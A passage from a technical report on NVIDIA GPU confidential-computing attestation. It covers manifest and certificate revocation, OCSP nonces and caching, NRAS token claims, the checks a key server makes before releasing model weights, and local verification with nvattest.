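NVIDIA could respond by deleting the manifest from the RIM service. That would stop new downloads, but verifiers could still use saved copies, and NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* explains how to read manifests from a local directory. Revoking the manifest's certificate would be more effective, because a verifier that checks revocation would then reject saved copies too.

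According to NVIDIA's guide for the Python software, a revoked status means the driver or VBIOS is "no longer usable" and the customer must switch to an unrevoked version. This implies that NVIDIA can revoke approval for some releases while leaving others valid.

NVIDIA doesn't appear to have publicly announced revoking any GPU manifest because of a security flaw. It documents more fully its use of certificate hold, a reversible form of revocation, for the manifests of pre-release drivers. Revoking a released version would be highly disruptive because attestation would fail on every GPU running it, including those whose owners had not yet had time to upgrade.

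Old manifests also stay available for a long time. The list from April 2025 still included driver 535.104.05, and NVIDIA's guide to manifests still uses that version in its download example, next to a sample file for driver 590.16. This shows that NVIDIA doesn't automatically withdraw an older manifest when it releases a newer one, but not that it keeps approving firmware it knows to be unsafe.

NVIDIA has other ways to move customers off old firmware. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* recommends firmware version 1.7.0 for Hopper HGX servers in Protected PCIe mode because of a reliability problem in version 1.6.0, where a GPU could disappear from the PCIe bus during boot. The same page warns that NVIDIA doesn't support rolling back from version 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier, but it doesn't specify whether the hardware would block an attempt.

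A company protecting model weights therefore shouldn't wait for NVIDIA to revoke a manifest. The verifier's results include the driver and VBIOS versions, so the company's key server can refuse versions with known flaws even when every measurement matches. A list of accepted versions is safer than a minimum version number because NVIDIA maintains several driver series at once. A recent release in a lower-numbered series can contain a fix that an early release in a higher-numbered series lacks.

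Someone at the company then has to follow NVIDIA's security bulletins, keep the list current, and coordinate each change with the data center operator. If they remove a version before the operator has upgraded, the key server won't release keys to machines still running it, and the model will go offline the next time those machines restart.

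## Certificate revocation and the OCSP responder

A signature can remain valid after someone steals the signing key or NVIDIA withdraws a manifest, so the verifier also needs to know whether anything has changed since NVIDIA issued the certificate. In both cases, NVIDIA revokes the certificate and reports the revocation through its OCSP service.

Unlike revocation, expiry can be checked with only a clock, because the issuer writes an expiry date into each certificate. A certificate may expire without ever having had anything wrong with it, and may be revoked years before its expiry date. NVIDIA advises customers to replace an expired manifest by moving to a newer driver or VBIOS, and to replace a GPU whose own certificate has expired. It recommends that customers stop using a GPU with a revoked certificate and obtain another.

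A certificate's expiry date limits the damage from a stolen key only if the software checking signatures enforces it. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* describes two leaked NVIDIA certificates that were used to sign Windows software and were unrelated to GPU attestation. All the malware found in circulation used the one that had expired in 2014. Windows still accepted it because Microsoft had made an exception for older drivers.

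### Which certificates the verifier queries

Each GPU attestation involves three certificate chains: the GPU's, the driver manifest's and the VBIOS manifest's. Since it opened, the OCSP service has covered all three for the H100. In August 2024 NVIDIA added the certificates of NVSwitches and their manifests.

Gu, Valdez and colleagues found that the verifier sends an OCSP request for each certificate in the GPU's chain (*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, 2025). NVIDIA likewise defines its verifiers' OCSP results as covering every certificate in each of the three chains.

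It is unclear what the responder, the server that answers certificate status requests, would report about the GPU's attestation certificate or the root certificate. The GPU signs its own attestation certificate, so NVIDIA may have no record of it. No higher authority can revoke the root, so NVIDIA would have to replace a compromised root by distributing new verifier software.

For the other certificates, the effect of a revocation depends on their position in the chain:

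| Revoked certificate | What then fails attestation |
|---|---|
| GPU's device identity | That GPU |
| Provisioner | Every GPU whose identity certificate that authority signed |
| Model | Every GPU whose chain passes through that authority |
| Driver manifest's signing certificate | Every GPU running that driver version |
| VBIOS manifest's signing certificate | Every GPU running that VBIOS version |

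The last two rows are based on the assumption that NVIDIA uses a separate signing certificate for each manifest. It probably does, because it can mark the manifest of a pre-release driver as revoked without affecting released drivers.

### NVIDIA's sample exchange

NVIDIA documents the OCSP exchange with a sample from September 11, 2024, made with the command-line tool OpenSSL. The request identifies the certificate by its issuer and serial number, and the response repeats these details before giving the status. The main fields are:

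| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer Name Hash | `27C00D8D...` | Hash of the issuing authority's name |
| Issuer Key Hash | `2D3E1FE0...` | Hash of the issuing authority's public key |
| Serial Number | `860BEA704EB340D4` | The number the authority gave this certificate |
| OCSP Response Status | successful | The responder was able to process the request |
| Responder Id | `9C88E9C0...` | Identifies the key that signed the response |
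| Produced At | September 11, 05:56:09 GMT | When the responder signed the response |
| Cert Status | good | The authority has not revoked the certificate |
| This Update | September 11, 05:56:09 GMT | When the responder knew this status to be correct |
| Next Update | September 12, 05:56:09 GMT | When newer information will be available, at the latest |

The definitions of the three times follow *Updates to the Lightweight Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) Profile* (Ito, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard for OCSP services with very large numbers of users. The standard postdates NVIDIA's sample but is a useful comparison.

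The sample uses SHA-1, an old hash function with known weaknesses, for the two issuer hashes, although the 2026 standard requires new clients to use SHA-256. Ito and colleagues don't consider SHA-1 a cryptographic risk here, because these hashes only identify the certificate. ECDSA with SHA-384 protects the response itself.

NVIDIA introduces the service as a way to check device identity certificates, but the certificate in the sample appears to belong to a manifest. The issuer key hash matches the key of an authority called "NVIDIA Reference Value L3 GH100 002", and manifests contain reference values.

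The sample command also turns off two protections. `-noverify` stops OpenSSL from verifying the signature on the response, and `-no_nonce` leaves the nonce out of the request. Anyone able to alter the traffic could therefore change "revoked" to "good", and OpenSSL would print the false answer. The command is suitable for inspecting the messages, but a company shouldn't copy it into a key server. NVIDIA's own verifiers report whether the response's signature and nonce were correct.

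### The responder's own certificate

An authority can delegate OCSP answers to a separate responder, so that it doesn't have to use its own signing key for routine queries. NVIDIA does this. The sample response includes the certificate of a responder called "NVIDIA OCSP Responder L3 GH100 002", which a client can check as follows:

1. The responder ID in the response matches the key identifier in this certificate, so the client knows which public key to use for the signature.
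2. The authority that issued the responder's certificate also issued the certificate in the query.
3. The responder's certificate allows its key to sign OCSP responses but not to issue certificates.

Requiring the permission in step 3 prevents other certificate holders from posing as the responder. Without this requirement, someone who stole a key for signing manifests could use it to declare that key's certificate good.

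The responder's certificate also contains a marker called OCSP No Check, which means clients should not check whether the authority has revoked this certificate. Without the marker, a client would need an answer from the responder to decide whether to trust the responder.

The disadvantage is that clients following the marker would keep trusting a stolen responder key until its certificate expired. The thief could sign "good" for any certificate from that authority, including revoked ones. A nonce wouldn't help, because the thief could include it in the false response. Ito and colleagues therefore recommend giving certificates with this marker relatively short lifetimes and renewing them regularly. They don't specify a lifetime, but the certificate in NVIDIA's sample was valid for three years, from October 31, 2023 to October 31, 2026, which is a long time for a stolen key to remain usable.

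That certificate has now expired. NVIDIA doesn't appear to have published the replacement or an account of how it renews responder certificates. Such an account would normally belong in the certificate policies and guidance sections listed on the website for NVIDIA Device Identity Services, which manages the company's device certificates.

The authority can renew the responder's certificate without involving customers. It can issue a new certificate to the responder, which then sends it with each response, and clients can check it against an authority they already trust.

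Failing to renew a responder certificate would affect many customers at once. Clients should reject a response signed under an expired responder certificate, even if nothing is wrong with the GPU or its manifests. NVIDIA probably has several expiry dates to track, because a delegated responder can sign responses only for the authority that issued its certificate, and the authority in the sample covers reference values for one chip.

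### Good, revoked, unknown and no answer

A "successful" response means only that the responder processed the request. The certificate's status is in a separate field, so a successful response can report that a certificate is revoked. A query can end in five ways:

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Good | The authority has not revoked the certificate |
| Revoked | The authority has revoked the certificate or placed it on hold |
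| Unknown | The responder does not recognize the certificate |
| Error message | The responder replied but gave no status |
| No reply | The request failed or timed out |

An OCSP status of "good" doesn't show that the certificate is within its validity dates or that it belongs to NVIDIA's chain, so a verifier has to check those separately. NVIDIA therefore reports the certificate's overall status and its OCSP status as two results. It groups unknown certificates with invalid ones in the overall status.

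A responder can return the error message "unauthorized" when it has no authoritative record of a certificate. The cause can be harmless, since Ito and colleagues allow responders to delete the records of expired certificates and advise clients not to request the status of those certificates.

Signed OCSP responses report a certificate's status as "good", "revoked" or "unknown", so an attacker who controls the network can't forge a "good" response. Error messages are unsigned, and the attacker can forge one or block the responder. This can prevent a verifier from receiving a "revoked" response.

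If a verifier treats a missing OCSP response as "good", an attacker could get a revoked certificate accepted by blocking the OCSP request. The risk is greatest when the verifier runs inside the rented VM, because the host operator controls its network connection. If the company's key server uses NRAS instead, the OCSP request doesn't pass through the host.

NRAS has separate error codes for these cases. According to NVIDIA, 5001 means the OCSP query failed, 5002 means the certificate is revoked and 5003 means its status is unknown. A company can therefore retry after a failed query without ignoring a revocation.

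### Nonces and cached answers

The nonce in an OCSP request is separate from the one in the GPU's report. The company's key server chooses the report nonce to make sure the GPU's evidence is new, while the verifier chooses the OCSP nonce to make sure the responder's answer is new. A replayed OCSP response would pass the report nonce check but fail the OCSP nonce check.

Suppose a host operator saved the "good" response from NVIDIA's sample, and NVIDIA revoked the certificate about four minutes later, at 06:00. A verifier that relied only on the time limits would accept the saved response until 05:56:09 the next day, almost 24 hours after the revocation. A verifier that required a new nonce would reject it immediately.

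A client that caches an OCSP response avoids another network request and can continue through a short outage, but the cached response can't contain a nonce the client has only just chosen. The client must give up the nonce check and accept an answer that may be as old as its validity period, which is 24 hours in the sample. NVIDIA supports both approaches in the tools that customers run. The *Usage* guide for the Python verifier shows that it sends a nonce by default, and the *OCSP Client* page describes an optional cache that never keeps a response past its next update time.

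Customers have less information about caching in the hosted verifier. The release notes for NRAS 3.5.1 mention a fix to cache invalidation, but NVIDIA doesn't specify there whether that cache holds OCSP responses.

In stapling, a web server fetches the OCSP response for its own certificate, stores it, and sends it to each visitor. Ito and colleagues recommend this for web connections and note that other protocols could use it too. In GPU attestation, the rented machine could send OCSP responses along with its evidence. The signatures would prevent the host operator from changing the responses, but the operator could choose the oldest one that was still valid.

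Without a nonce, the verifier also depends on an accurate clock. If the clock is slow, the verifier can accept an expired response, and if it is fast, the verifier can reject one that is still valid. This is a particular concern in a rented VM whose clock depends on the host.

A nonce shows that the responder signed the answer after receiving the request, but the answer can't reflect a key theft that NVIDIA hasn't discovered. NVIDIA might take weeks to discover a theft, in which case a further delay of up to a day would make little difference.

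Even so, a company protecting model weights has good reason to require the nonce. It can't take back a decryption key after releasing it, and it needs a new OCSP response only when a machine asks for that key. The standard described by Ito and colleagues discourages nonces mainly to reduce the load from millions of clients, but load matters less for a key server that handles only occasional restarts.

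Ito and colleagues advise clients not to reject a response just because it lacks a nonce, since some responders can't return one. But they require a client to reject such a response if it knows the responder supports nonces. NVIDIA's verifiers send a nonce by default and check for a match, so a customer's verifier should be able to reject responses without one.

### Certificate hold and pre-release drivers

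NVIDIA puts the certificates for the manifests of pre-release drivers, which it calls "PID drops", on hold, the reversible form of revocation. The OCSP responder reports these certificates as revoked and gives certificate hold as the reason. A verifier that ignores the reason can't distinguish a pre-release driver from one that NVIDIA has withdrawn.

NRAS used to accept manifests on hold, so a company that relied on its overall result could have released a key to a GPU running pre-release firmware without deciding to allow such firmware. Since version 3.3, released on December 5, 2024, NRAS has rejected manifests on hold unless the client includes the header `X-NVIDIA-OCSP-ALLOW-CERT-HOLD` with the value `true`. NVIDIA's Python software for customers has an equivalent setting, which is off by default.

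Under NVIDIA's convention, a manifest on hold is unfinished, while one revoked for any other reason should no longer be used by customers. Unfinished firmware can also be unsafe, since testing before release may uncover flaws that NVIDIA still has to fix. The distinction is useful to a developer who wants to try a new driver, but a company deciding where to send its model weights would normally reject both kinds of manifest.

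The convention also depends on NVIDIA using holds only for pre-release drivers. Certificate issuers can use a hold to suspend a certificate while they investigate a problem. If NVIDIA did this with a released driver, clients that had opted in to pre-release drivers would accept the suspended manifest too. There is no public sign that NVIDIA has used a hold this way, but the header doesn't limit the exception to a named driver version.

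A company that tests pre-release drivers can reduce this risk by using a separate key server for its test machines and keeping production keys off it. The company should also control what sends the request to NRAS. If software in the VM calls NRAS and forwards the token, that software controls whether the request includes the header, so the key server would need to check for the warning that NVIDIA's verifiers add when a certificate is on hold.

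Before installing a driver, customers can check its manifest status in NVIDIA's compatibility matrix. The page lists `CERTHOLD` as one such status.

### Revocation lists and known cases

A certificate revocation list is an older alternative to OCSP. The issuer signs and publishes a list of the serial numbers of its revoked certificates. A verifier downloads the list and can then check any number of certificates without contacting the issuer again until it needs a newer list.

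A downloadable revocation list would suit a data center with no internet access, because staff could bring in updated copies by hand. It would also give NVIDIA less information about its customers, because the download wouldn't show which GPU is being checked. An OCSP request contains the certificate's serial number, so a query about a device identity certificate shows NVIDIA that someone is checking that particular GPU.

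A certificate revocation list can't include a verifier's nonce, so it has the same weakness as a cached OCSP response. If NVIDIA revokes a certificate after publishing a list, customers won't find out until they download the next one. An attacker who can block the download can keep a verifier on the old list until it expires.

For certificates that support both OCSP and revocation lists, Ito and colleagues advise clients to try OCSP first and allow them to fetch the list if the responder doesn't reply. NVIDIA's instructions for its GPU verifiers describe only OCSP checks, so customers don't have a documented list to use as a fallback.

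There appears to be no public case of NVIDIA revoking a GPU's certificate. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because the OCSP service returns the status only of certificates that a client can already identify. The owner of a GPU with a revoked certificate would see attestation fail but might not publicize it. A public revocation list would at least let anyone count the entries.

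## Verdicts from the hosted verifier

When NRAS checks the evidence, a company's key server can use the signed reply to decide whether to release a key, without fetching manifests or OCSP responses itself. The reply contains about thirty fields for each GPU and one overall result, and a key server that reads only the overall result can release a key when it shouldn't.

### The request

NVIDIA's *Attest GPU V3* gives the contents of a request:

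- the nonce, written as 64 hexadecimal characters (32 bytes)
- the GPU's architecture
- `evidence_list`, which has one entry per GPU, each with the GPU's evidence and certificates

The evidence consists of the SPDM request and response, encoded as text.

Clients send NVSwitch evidence to a separate endpoint, `/v3/attest/switch`. A Hopper server in Protected PCIe mode has eight GPUs and four NVSwitches, so its client must send at least two requests, and the key server must check two overall results.

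NVIDIA has released four versions of this interface:

| API version | Reply | Claims version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One token for one GPU | 1.0 |
| 2 | Overall token plus one token per device | 1.0 |
| 3 | Overall token plus one token per device | 2.0 |
| 4 | Overall token plus one token per device | 2.0 or 3.0 |

A *claim* is one named result inside a token. The API and the claims have separate version numbers, which are easy to confuse. Version 3 of the API returns version 2.0 claims, but Intel (2026) uses the name "NRAS V3 token format" for tokens with version 3.0 claims. Developers can check the claims version in the `x-nvidia-ver` claim.

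### The signed reply

Each token is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed statements on the web. The reply as a whole follows the Entity Attestation Token standard, which Lundblade (2025) and coauthors published in April 2025. NVIDIA's *Command Reference* for its attestation tool shows the layout, here for two GPUs:

```
[
  ["JWT", "<overall token>"],
  {
    "GPU-0": "<token for the first GPU>",
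    "GPU-1": "<token for the second GPU>"
  }
]
```

The device tokens are in the same order as the evidence in the request. The overall token contains the claims version, the issuer, the subject, the nonce and the overall result. Its `submods` field holds a SHA-256 digest of each device's claims.

These digests tie the device tokens to the overall token. Suppose every GPU passes, but one runs a driver that the company no longer accepts. A host operator who could alter the reply might replace that GPU's token with one from a GPU running an accepted driver. The replacement would have a valid NVIDIA signature but wouldn't match the digest in the overall token.

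Intel's Trust Authority forwards GPU evidence to NRAS, verifies the token NRAS returns, and copies the claims into its own token. A company using that service checks Intel's signature and relies on Intel to have checked NVIDIA's.

### The main claims in version 3.0

The table groups the main claims for a GPU. Most of the full names begin with `x-nvidia-gpu-`, which the table leaves out.

| Group | Claims | Contents |
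|---|---|---|
| Identity | `hwmodel`, `ueid`, `oemid` | Chip model, unique device identifier and manufacturer |
| Freshness | `eat_nonce`, `attestation-report-nonce-match` | The nonce, and whether the report contains it |
| Report | `attestation-report-parsed`, `attestation-report-signature-verified` | Whether NRAS could read the report and verify its signature |
| Certificates | `attestation-report-cert-chain`, `driver-rim-cert-chain`, `vbios-rim-cert-chain` | The state of each certificate chain |
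| Manifests | `driver-rim-fetched`, `driver-rim-signature-verified`, `driver-rim-version-match` and others, with equivalents for the VBIOS | Whether NRAS found a valid manifest for the right version |
| Measurements | `measres` | Whether the measurements matched |
| Device state | `secboot`, `dbgstat` | Whether secure boot and debugging are on |

The nonce-match claim shows only that the nonce in the report matches the nonce in the request to NRAS, which the sender chooses. A host operator could send an old report with its old nonce, and NRAS would return a new token in which the two match. The key server can catch this replay by comparing the token's `eat_nonce` claim, which would still contain the old nonce, with the nonce it issued.

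Each certificate claim has six fields: an expiry date, a general status, the OCSP status, two checks on the OCSP response, and the reason for any revocation. In Intel's sample result for Blackwell GPUs, the VBIOS manifest's certificate expires in October 2027 and the driver manifest's in December 2027. A company can use expiry dates to plan upgrades before attestation starts to fail.

The expiry date for the GPU's own certificate chain is December 31, 9999, the conventional value for a certificate with no set end date. NVIDIA doesn't specify which certificate in the chain this date belongs to. If it is the GPU's identity certificate, a stolen key would remain usable until NVIDIA revoked the certificate.

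`measres` is either "success" or "fail". In version 1.0, NRAS could also return the index of each mismatched record with its expected and reported values. NVIDIA's lists for versions 2.0 and 3.0 don't include those details, so a company diagnosing a failure may need to run the comparison itself.

`secboot` should be true and `dbgstat` should be "disabled". NVIDIA doesn't document which claims determine the overall result, so a key server should check both itself. The example policy in the *Command Reference* checks both claims for every device.

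NVIDIA's *nvSwitch Claims* lists similar claims for switches, except that a switch has only one manifest, for its BIOS. Both lists also contain optional identifiers for the links between GPUs and switches. A relying party can compare these identifiers to confirm that the GPUs connect only to switches that passed.

### The architecture check

The claims guide defines the architecture check as testing whether the GPU is "AMPERE or HOPPER". If this definition is taken literally, every Blackwell GPU would fail the check, although NVIDIA's release notes list Blackwell as supported.

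Newer documentation indicates that the definition is out of date. NVIDIA's *User Guide* for its attestation software lists Blackwell servers with one or several GPUs as supported. In Intel's sample from June 2026, this check is `true` for two GPUs with the Blackwell model name GB100. The client declares an architecture in its request, so the check may now compare the report with that declaration, but NVIDIA hasn't documented this.

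A company that wants to accept only Blackwell GPUs should therefore check `hwmodel`. It should first look at the exact text in a real token, because model names can be longer than expected. For example, the model name for an NVSwitch in NVIDIA's sample is `LS_10 A01 FSP BROM`.

### Why version 3.0 split the claims

Version 2.0 combined groups of checks into single true-or-false claims. One claim covered five conditions for the GPU's certificates: the chain was valid, it belonged to NVIDIA, no certificate had expired, NVIDIA had revoked none of them, and the firmware identifier in the certificate matched the one in the report.

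Suppose that only the firmware identifiers differ. Version 2.0 returns `false`, just as it would for an expired or revoked certificate:

| Cause | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Expired certificate | `false` | Certificate status "expired" |
| Revoked certificate | `false` | Certificate status "revoked", with the reason |
| Different firmware identifiers | `false` | Certificate status "valid", firmware match `false` |

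The three causes require different responses. An expired or revoked certificate may mean replacing the GPU, but a firmware mismatch on a GPU with valid certificates suggests a problem with the evidence or the firmware. An administrator with only the version 2.0 claim might return a working GPU, or assume that a certificate had expired and overlook tampering.

The change also creates a risk for companies that upgrade. In version 2.0, `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-rim-signature-verified` was true only if the driver manifest had the right structure, valid and unrevoked certificates, a valid signature and the right version. Version 3.0 keeps the name, but the claim now covers only the signature. It can therefore be true even if NVIDIA has revoked the manifest's certificate, because the revocation appears in a separate claim. A policy that relied on the old claim would need new checks for the manifest's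 structure, certificates and version.

The names and values in NRAS tokens have also changed between versions. A successful measurement comparison is marked "comparison-successful" in version 1.0 tokens and "success" in later ones, so a policy written for version 1.0 would reject every GPU when checking later tokens.

### What the relying party must check

A valid signature doesn't mean that the GPU passed, because NRAS can sign a token whose overall result is `false`. Before releasing a key, the company's server should make all of these checks:

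1. **Signature.** Verify every token with the public keys that NVIDIA publishes at `/.well-known/jwks.json` on the NRAS server. Don't accept a key, or an address for one, from the token itself, since a forger could supply their own.
2. **Issuer.** Confirm that `iss` is the address of NRAS. NVIDIA's local verifier produces claims in the same format, so the format alone doesn't identify the issuer.
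3. **Expiry.** Reject expired tokens. NVIDIA's claims guide doesn't list an expiry time, so the company should confirm that its tokens contain one. It can also set its own limit by accepting each nonce only once and only for a few minutes.
4. **Nonce.** Compare `eat_nonce` with the value the key server issued for this request.
5. **Overall result.** Require `true`.
6. **Device tokens.** Check that there is one for every expected GPU and switch, that each matches its digest, and that no two have the same device identifier.
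7. **Device state.** For each device, require successful measurements, secure boot on and debugging disabled. Reject any warning about a certificate on hold.
8. **Versions.** Compare the driver, VBIOS and hardware model with the company's own list.

Customers can automate claim checks with a policy in Rego, a language for writing access rules, but NVIDIA's examples are only a starting point. The policy in NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation* is meant to require matching measurements, but its condition is just `result.measres`. Rego accepts any value there except `false`, so the text "fail" would satisfy it. The overall result should still stop a GPU with mismatched measurements. A correct version of the condition checks that `measres` equals "success".

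That policy and the one in the *Command Reference* also apply their conditions to "every" result in a list. In Rego, such a rule succeeds if the list is empty, so the company's policy should check the number of results as well.

### A true result that should lead to refusal

In a hypothetical case, a company wants to run a model across eight Blackwell GPUs in one confidential VM. When the software in the VM requests evidence, one GPU returns an error. The software skips that GPU and sends evidence from the other seven to NRAS.

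The key server then finds the following:

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Signature, issuer and expiry | Valid |
| Nonce | Matches |
| Overall result | `true` |
| Measurements on each GPU | "success" |
| Secure boot and debugging | On and disabled |
| Driver and VBIOS versions | On the company's list |
| Device tokens | Seven, where the company expects eight |

The key server should not release the key. NRAS has correctly reported that the seven GPUs passed, but it has no information about the eighth. With the key, the VM might load part of the model onto an unchecked GPU.

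Client software can prevent some of these cases. Intel's C client, for example, stops with an error if the machine contains any unsupported type of GPU. The key server should still count the tokens, since it might receive a request from software without this check.

### Appraisal and authorization

NRAS handles *appraisal* (judging the evidence) and leaves *authorization* (deciding what to allow as a result) to the company using the GPUs. NRAS can establish that seven GPUs are genuine and match their manifests, but only the company knows that it needs eight, which drivers it trusts and how valuable its model is.

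NVIDIA's *GPU Evidence Verification* makes the same division, describing NRAS as a service that appraises evidence to produce results for a relying party. NVIDIA's other documentation can blur the distinction by also using "appraisal policy" for the customer's own rules.

NVIDIA's attestation software has separate error codes for failures at each stage. `NVAT_RC_NRAS_TOKEN_INVALID` means the software couldn't verify the token, `NVAT_RC_OVERALL_RESULT_FALSE` means the GPU failed appraisal, and `NVAT_RC_RP_POLICY_MISMATCH` means the results didn't meet the customer's policy. If this software runs inside the rented VM, its policy check is only as trustworthy as the VM, so the key server should apply the policy again.

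In the forum thread *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, a developer's attestation with the local verifier returned "True", but the policy check then returned "False" because of a claim called `x-nv-gpu-vbios-index-conflict`. NVIDIA's list of claims for the version in use has `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-index-no-conflict` instead, so the cause was probably an outdated name in the policy rather than a fault in the GPU.

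Companies that use another attestation service need to know which of these decisions it makes for them. By default, Intel's Trust Authority issues a token even when the evidence fails the customer's policy, so the relying party has to check the policy result. Intel warns customers never to rely on its default policy alone.

Staff at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting a format that would give relying parties more detail. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single token for an Intel confidential VM and its GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The draft separates values copied from the evidence from conclusions the verifier added. It gives a status for every certificate in a chain and names the GPU components that matched, didn't match or had no reference value. In the draft's sample, the GPU's fuses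 and one group of firmware have no reference value, yet the GPU's status is "affirming", the format's term for a positive result.

The draft also includes a purpose claim, so a relying party can reject a result produced for routine infrastructure checks when it needs one for confidential computing. But the draft assumes GPUs don't exchange confidential data over NVLink, so it doesn't yet cover a model that Blackwell GPUs share over encrypted links.

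The CPU part of the same sample has a security status of "OutOfDate" and lists two Intel security advisories, but the CPU's status and the overall status are both still "affirming". A company could reasonably accept that machine for a test model but refuse to send it the weights of its most valuable model.

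## Verification on the customer's own machine

Customers who don't want NRAS to evaluate their GPUs' evidence can run NVIDIA's verification code themselves to check the signatures and compare the measurements. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, this code still depends on NVIDIA's RIM and OCSP services for manifests and certificate statuses. The optional local GPU verifier in Intel's Trust Authority depends on the same services.

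"Local" therefore means that the customer controls the software doing the comparison. That software may still need a network connection, and it can run on a different machine from the GPU. NVIDIA's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* also lists a "Local GPU Verifier", but in that arrangement it only collects the evidence, and NRAS does the verification.

### The Python verifier and its C++ successor

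NVIDIA's original local verifier is a Python program in nvtrust, an open-source repository that also contains tools for setting a GPU's confidential mode and starting confidential VMs. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the program describes five modules:

- `nvmlHandler` gets the report, certificates and driver version from the GPU's management library.
- `rim` checks a manifest's structure and signature.
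- `attestation` extracts the measurements from the report and checks the report's signature.
- `verifier` compares the measurements with the reference values.
- `cc_admin` runs the whole process.

NVIDIA discourages customers from running this program on its own in production and recommends the Attestation SDK, a programming library that includes the verifier. A developer using the SDK can switch from NRAS to local verification by changing one argument from `REMOTE` to `LOCAL`. NVIDIA's *Release/v2.3.0* added settings for the RIM and OCSP addresses, so the verifier can also fetch its data from a server the customer runs.

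The Python SDK and its verifier are deprecated. NVIDIA added a warning to version 2.7.0 on March 24, 2026, giving September 15 as the end of support. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* still describes the SDK as Python-based.

The replacement is a C++ SDK called NVAT, with a command-line tool, `nvattest`, and interfaces for C and Rust. Version 1.0.0 came out in January 2026. NVIDIA's (2026) download archive lists version 1.2.0, from March, as the latest release. The SDK's documentation, which NVIDIA updated in June, directs readers to GitHub for current releases.

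| | Python SDK and local verifier | C++ SDK and `nvattest` |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Deprecated, with support ending September 15, 2026 | Current |
| Highest documented version | 2.7.0 | 1.2.0 |
| Blackwell support | RTX PRO 6000 since version 2.6.0, multi-GPU mode since 2.6.3 | Single and multiple GPUs |
| Hopper's Protected PCIe mode | Separate verifier, version 1.x, also deprecated | Separate verifier, version 2.0.0 |

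For Blackwell GPUs, NVIDIA tells users of the Python SDK to also install a driver that supports confidential computing on their particular device, such as one from the R575 series.

NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the C++ SDK lists "secure JWT signing in local verifiers" among the SDK's improvements, which implies that the Python version's signing was inadequate. In the new SDK, the customer supplies a private key to sign the result. Without one, the result is unsigned, according to NVIDIA's *nvat_detached_eat_options_create*. The default issuer name is `NVAT-LOCAL-VERIFIER`, but anyone can write that name into a token, so a relying party that accepts local results must check the signature with a public key it already trusts.

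### Where the verifier runs

NVIDIA's quick-start instructions tell customers to run this command inside the confidential VM:

```
nvattest attest --device gpu --verifier local
```

Software in the VM can use the result to decide whether to send data to the GPU. If the host operator has attached a GPU with altered firmware, for example, an honest verifier in the VM will report the mismatch. After the GPU passes, the user still has to set its ready state with a separate command.

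The company's key server, however, can't check what is running in the VM. The host operator could start a VM containing a modified copy of `nvattest` that reports success for any GPU, or even with no GPU present. The key server would receive the same message that an unmodified copy sends after a successful verification.

Signing the result doesn't solve this problem, because the VM needs a signing key. If the company puts the key in an ordinary disk image, the host operator can copy it. If the company encrypts the image, the VM needs another key to decrypt it, and the company has to decide whether to release that key. The VM could generate its own signing key when it starts, but a VM modified by the operator could do the same.

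Evidence from the CPU can solve this problem. The CPU signs a report that identifies the software the VM started with, and the VM can add a short value to that report. The VM can generate a signing key pair, include a hash of the public key in the report, and sign the GPU result with the private key. The key server can then confirm that the VM started with the company's software, including an unmodified verifier, and that this VM holds the key used to sign the GPU result.

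This approach can work, but the company must know the expected measurements of every VM image it uses. Each update to the verifier changes the image, so the company has to approve new measurements. The verifier still reaches the OCSP service through the host's network.

It is usually simpler to run the verifier on the key server. The `nvattest` tool can collect evidence on one machine and check it on another:

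1. The key server generates a nonce and sends it to the VM.
2. The VM runs `nvattest collect-evidence --device gpu --nonce <nonce> --format json` and returns the output, along with evidence from the CPU.
3. The key server saves the GPU evidence as a file and checks it with the command below. During this step it contacts the RIM and OCSP services.
4. The key server checks the CPU evidence, applies the company's policy to both results and decides whether to release the key.

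```
nvattest attest --device gpu --verifier local \
  --nonce <nonce> \
  --gpu-evidence-source file \
  --gpu-evidence-file gpu_evidence.json \
  --format json
```

A modified VM can no longer fake a passing result, because the key server checks the GPU's signature itself. The nonce in step 3 must come from the key server's own records, because a script that copied it from the evidence file's nonce field would accept an old report.

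The key server probably doesn't need an NVIDIA GPU to verify evidence, because NVIDIA's build instructions require the GPU management library only for collecting it. But NVIDIA may not officially support this setup. Its quick-start page limits confidential-computing attestation to confidential VMs running Ubuntu 22.04 or 24.04, while its command reference allows checking saved evidence in a "custom attestation workflow". A company planning to depend on this setup should ask NVIDIA whether it is supported.

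CPU evidence is still needed when the GPU verifier moves, because the key server sends the decryption key to the VM. The internet draft *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (2026) requires the relying party to verify the CPU, the VM's boot process and the GPUs before it releases secrets. The draft also includes a temporary key for delivering those secrets securely.

NVIDIA recommends a similar separation for confidential containers, with Trustee, an open-source service that checks evidence and releases secrets, running in a trusted environment outside the workload. According to NVIDIA, Trustee sends GPU evidence to NRAS by default, so a company that wants to do its own GPU verification has to change that setting.

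### Three arrangements compared

NVIDIA also offers Trust Outpost, which runs on the customer's premises and stores data from the RIM and OCSP services. Customers have to contact NVIDIA for access.

| | NRAS | Local verifier with online services | Trust Outpost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the verification code | NVIDIA | The customer | The customer |
| Who signs the result | NVIDIA | The customer, or nobody | Not publicly documented |
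| Remaining network calls | To NRAS | To the RIM and OCSP services | To Trust Outpost, which needs updates from NVIDIA |
| Agreement for commercial use | Paid license | Paid license | Paid license and NVIDIA's approval for access |
| NVIDIA's security rating | Highest | High | High |

It's unclear how much of the verification Trust Outpost does. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* calls it a "comprehensive GPU attestation solution", but the license terms define it only as software for deploying a cache of RIM and OCSP data. If it is only a cache, the customer also needs a verifier such as `nvattest`, which would sign the result with the customer's key.

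Commercial customers who verify locally still need a paid license from NVIDIA. The nvtrust code is available under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, but the paid license covers commercial use of the SDK and Trust Outpost as well as the online services.

### Is NRAS the "Most Secure" option?

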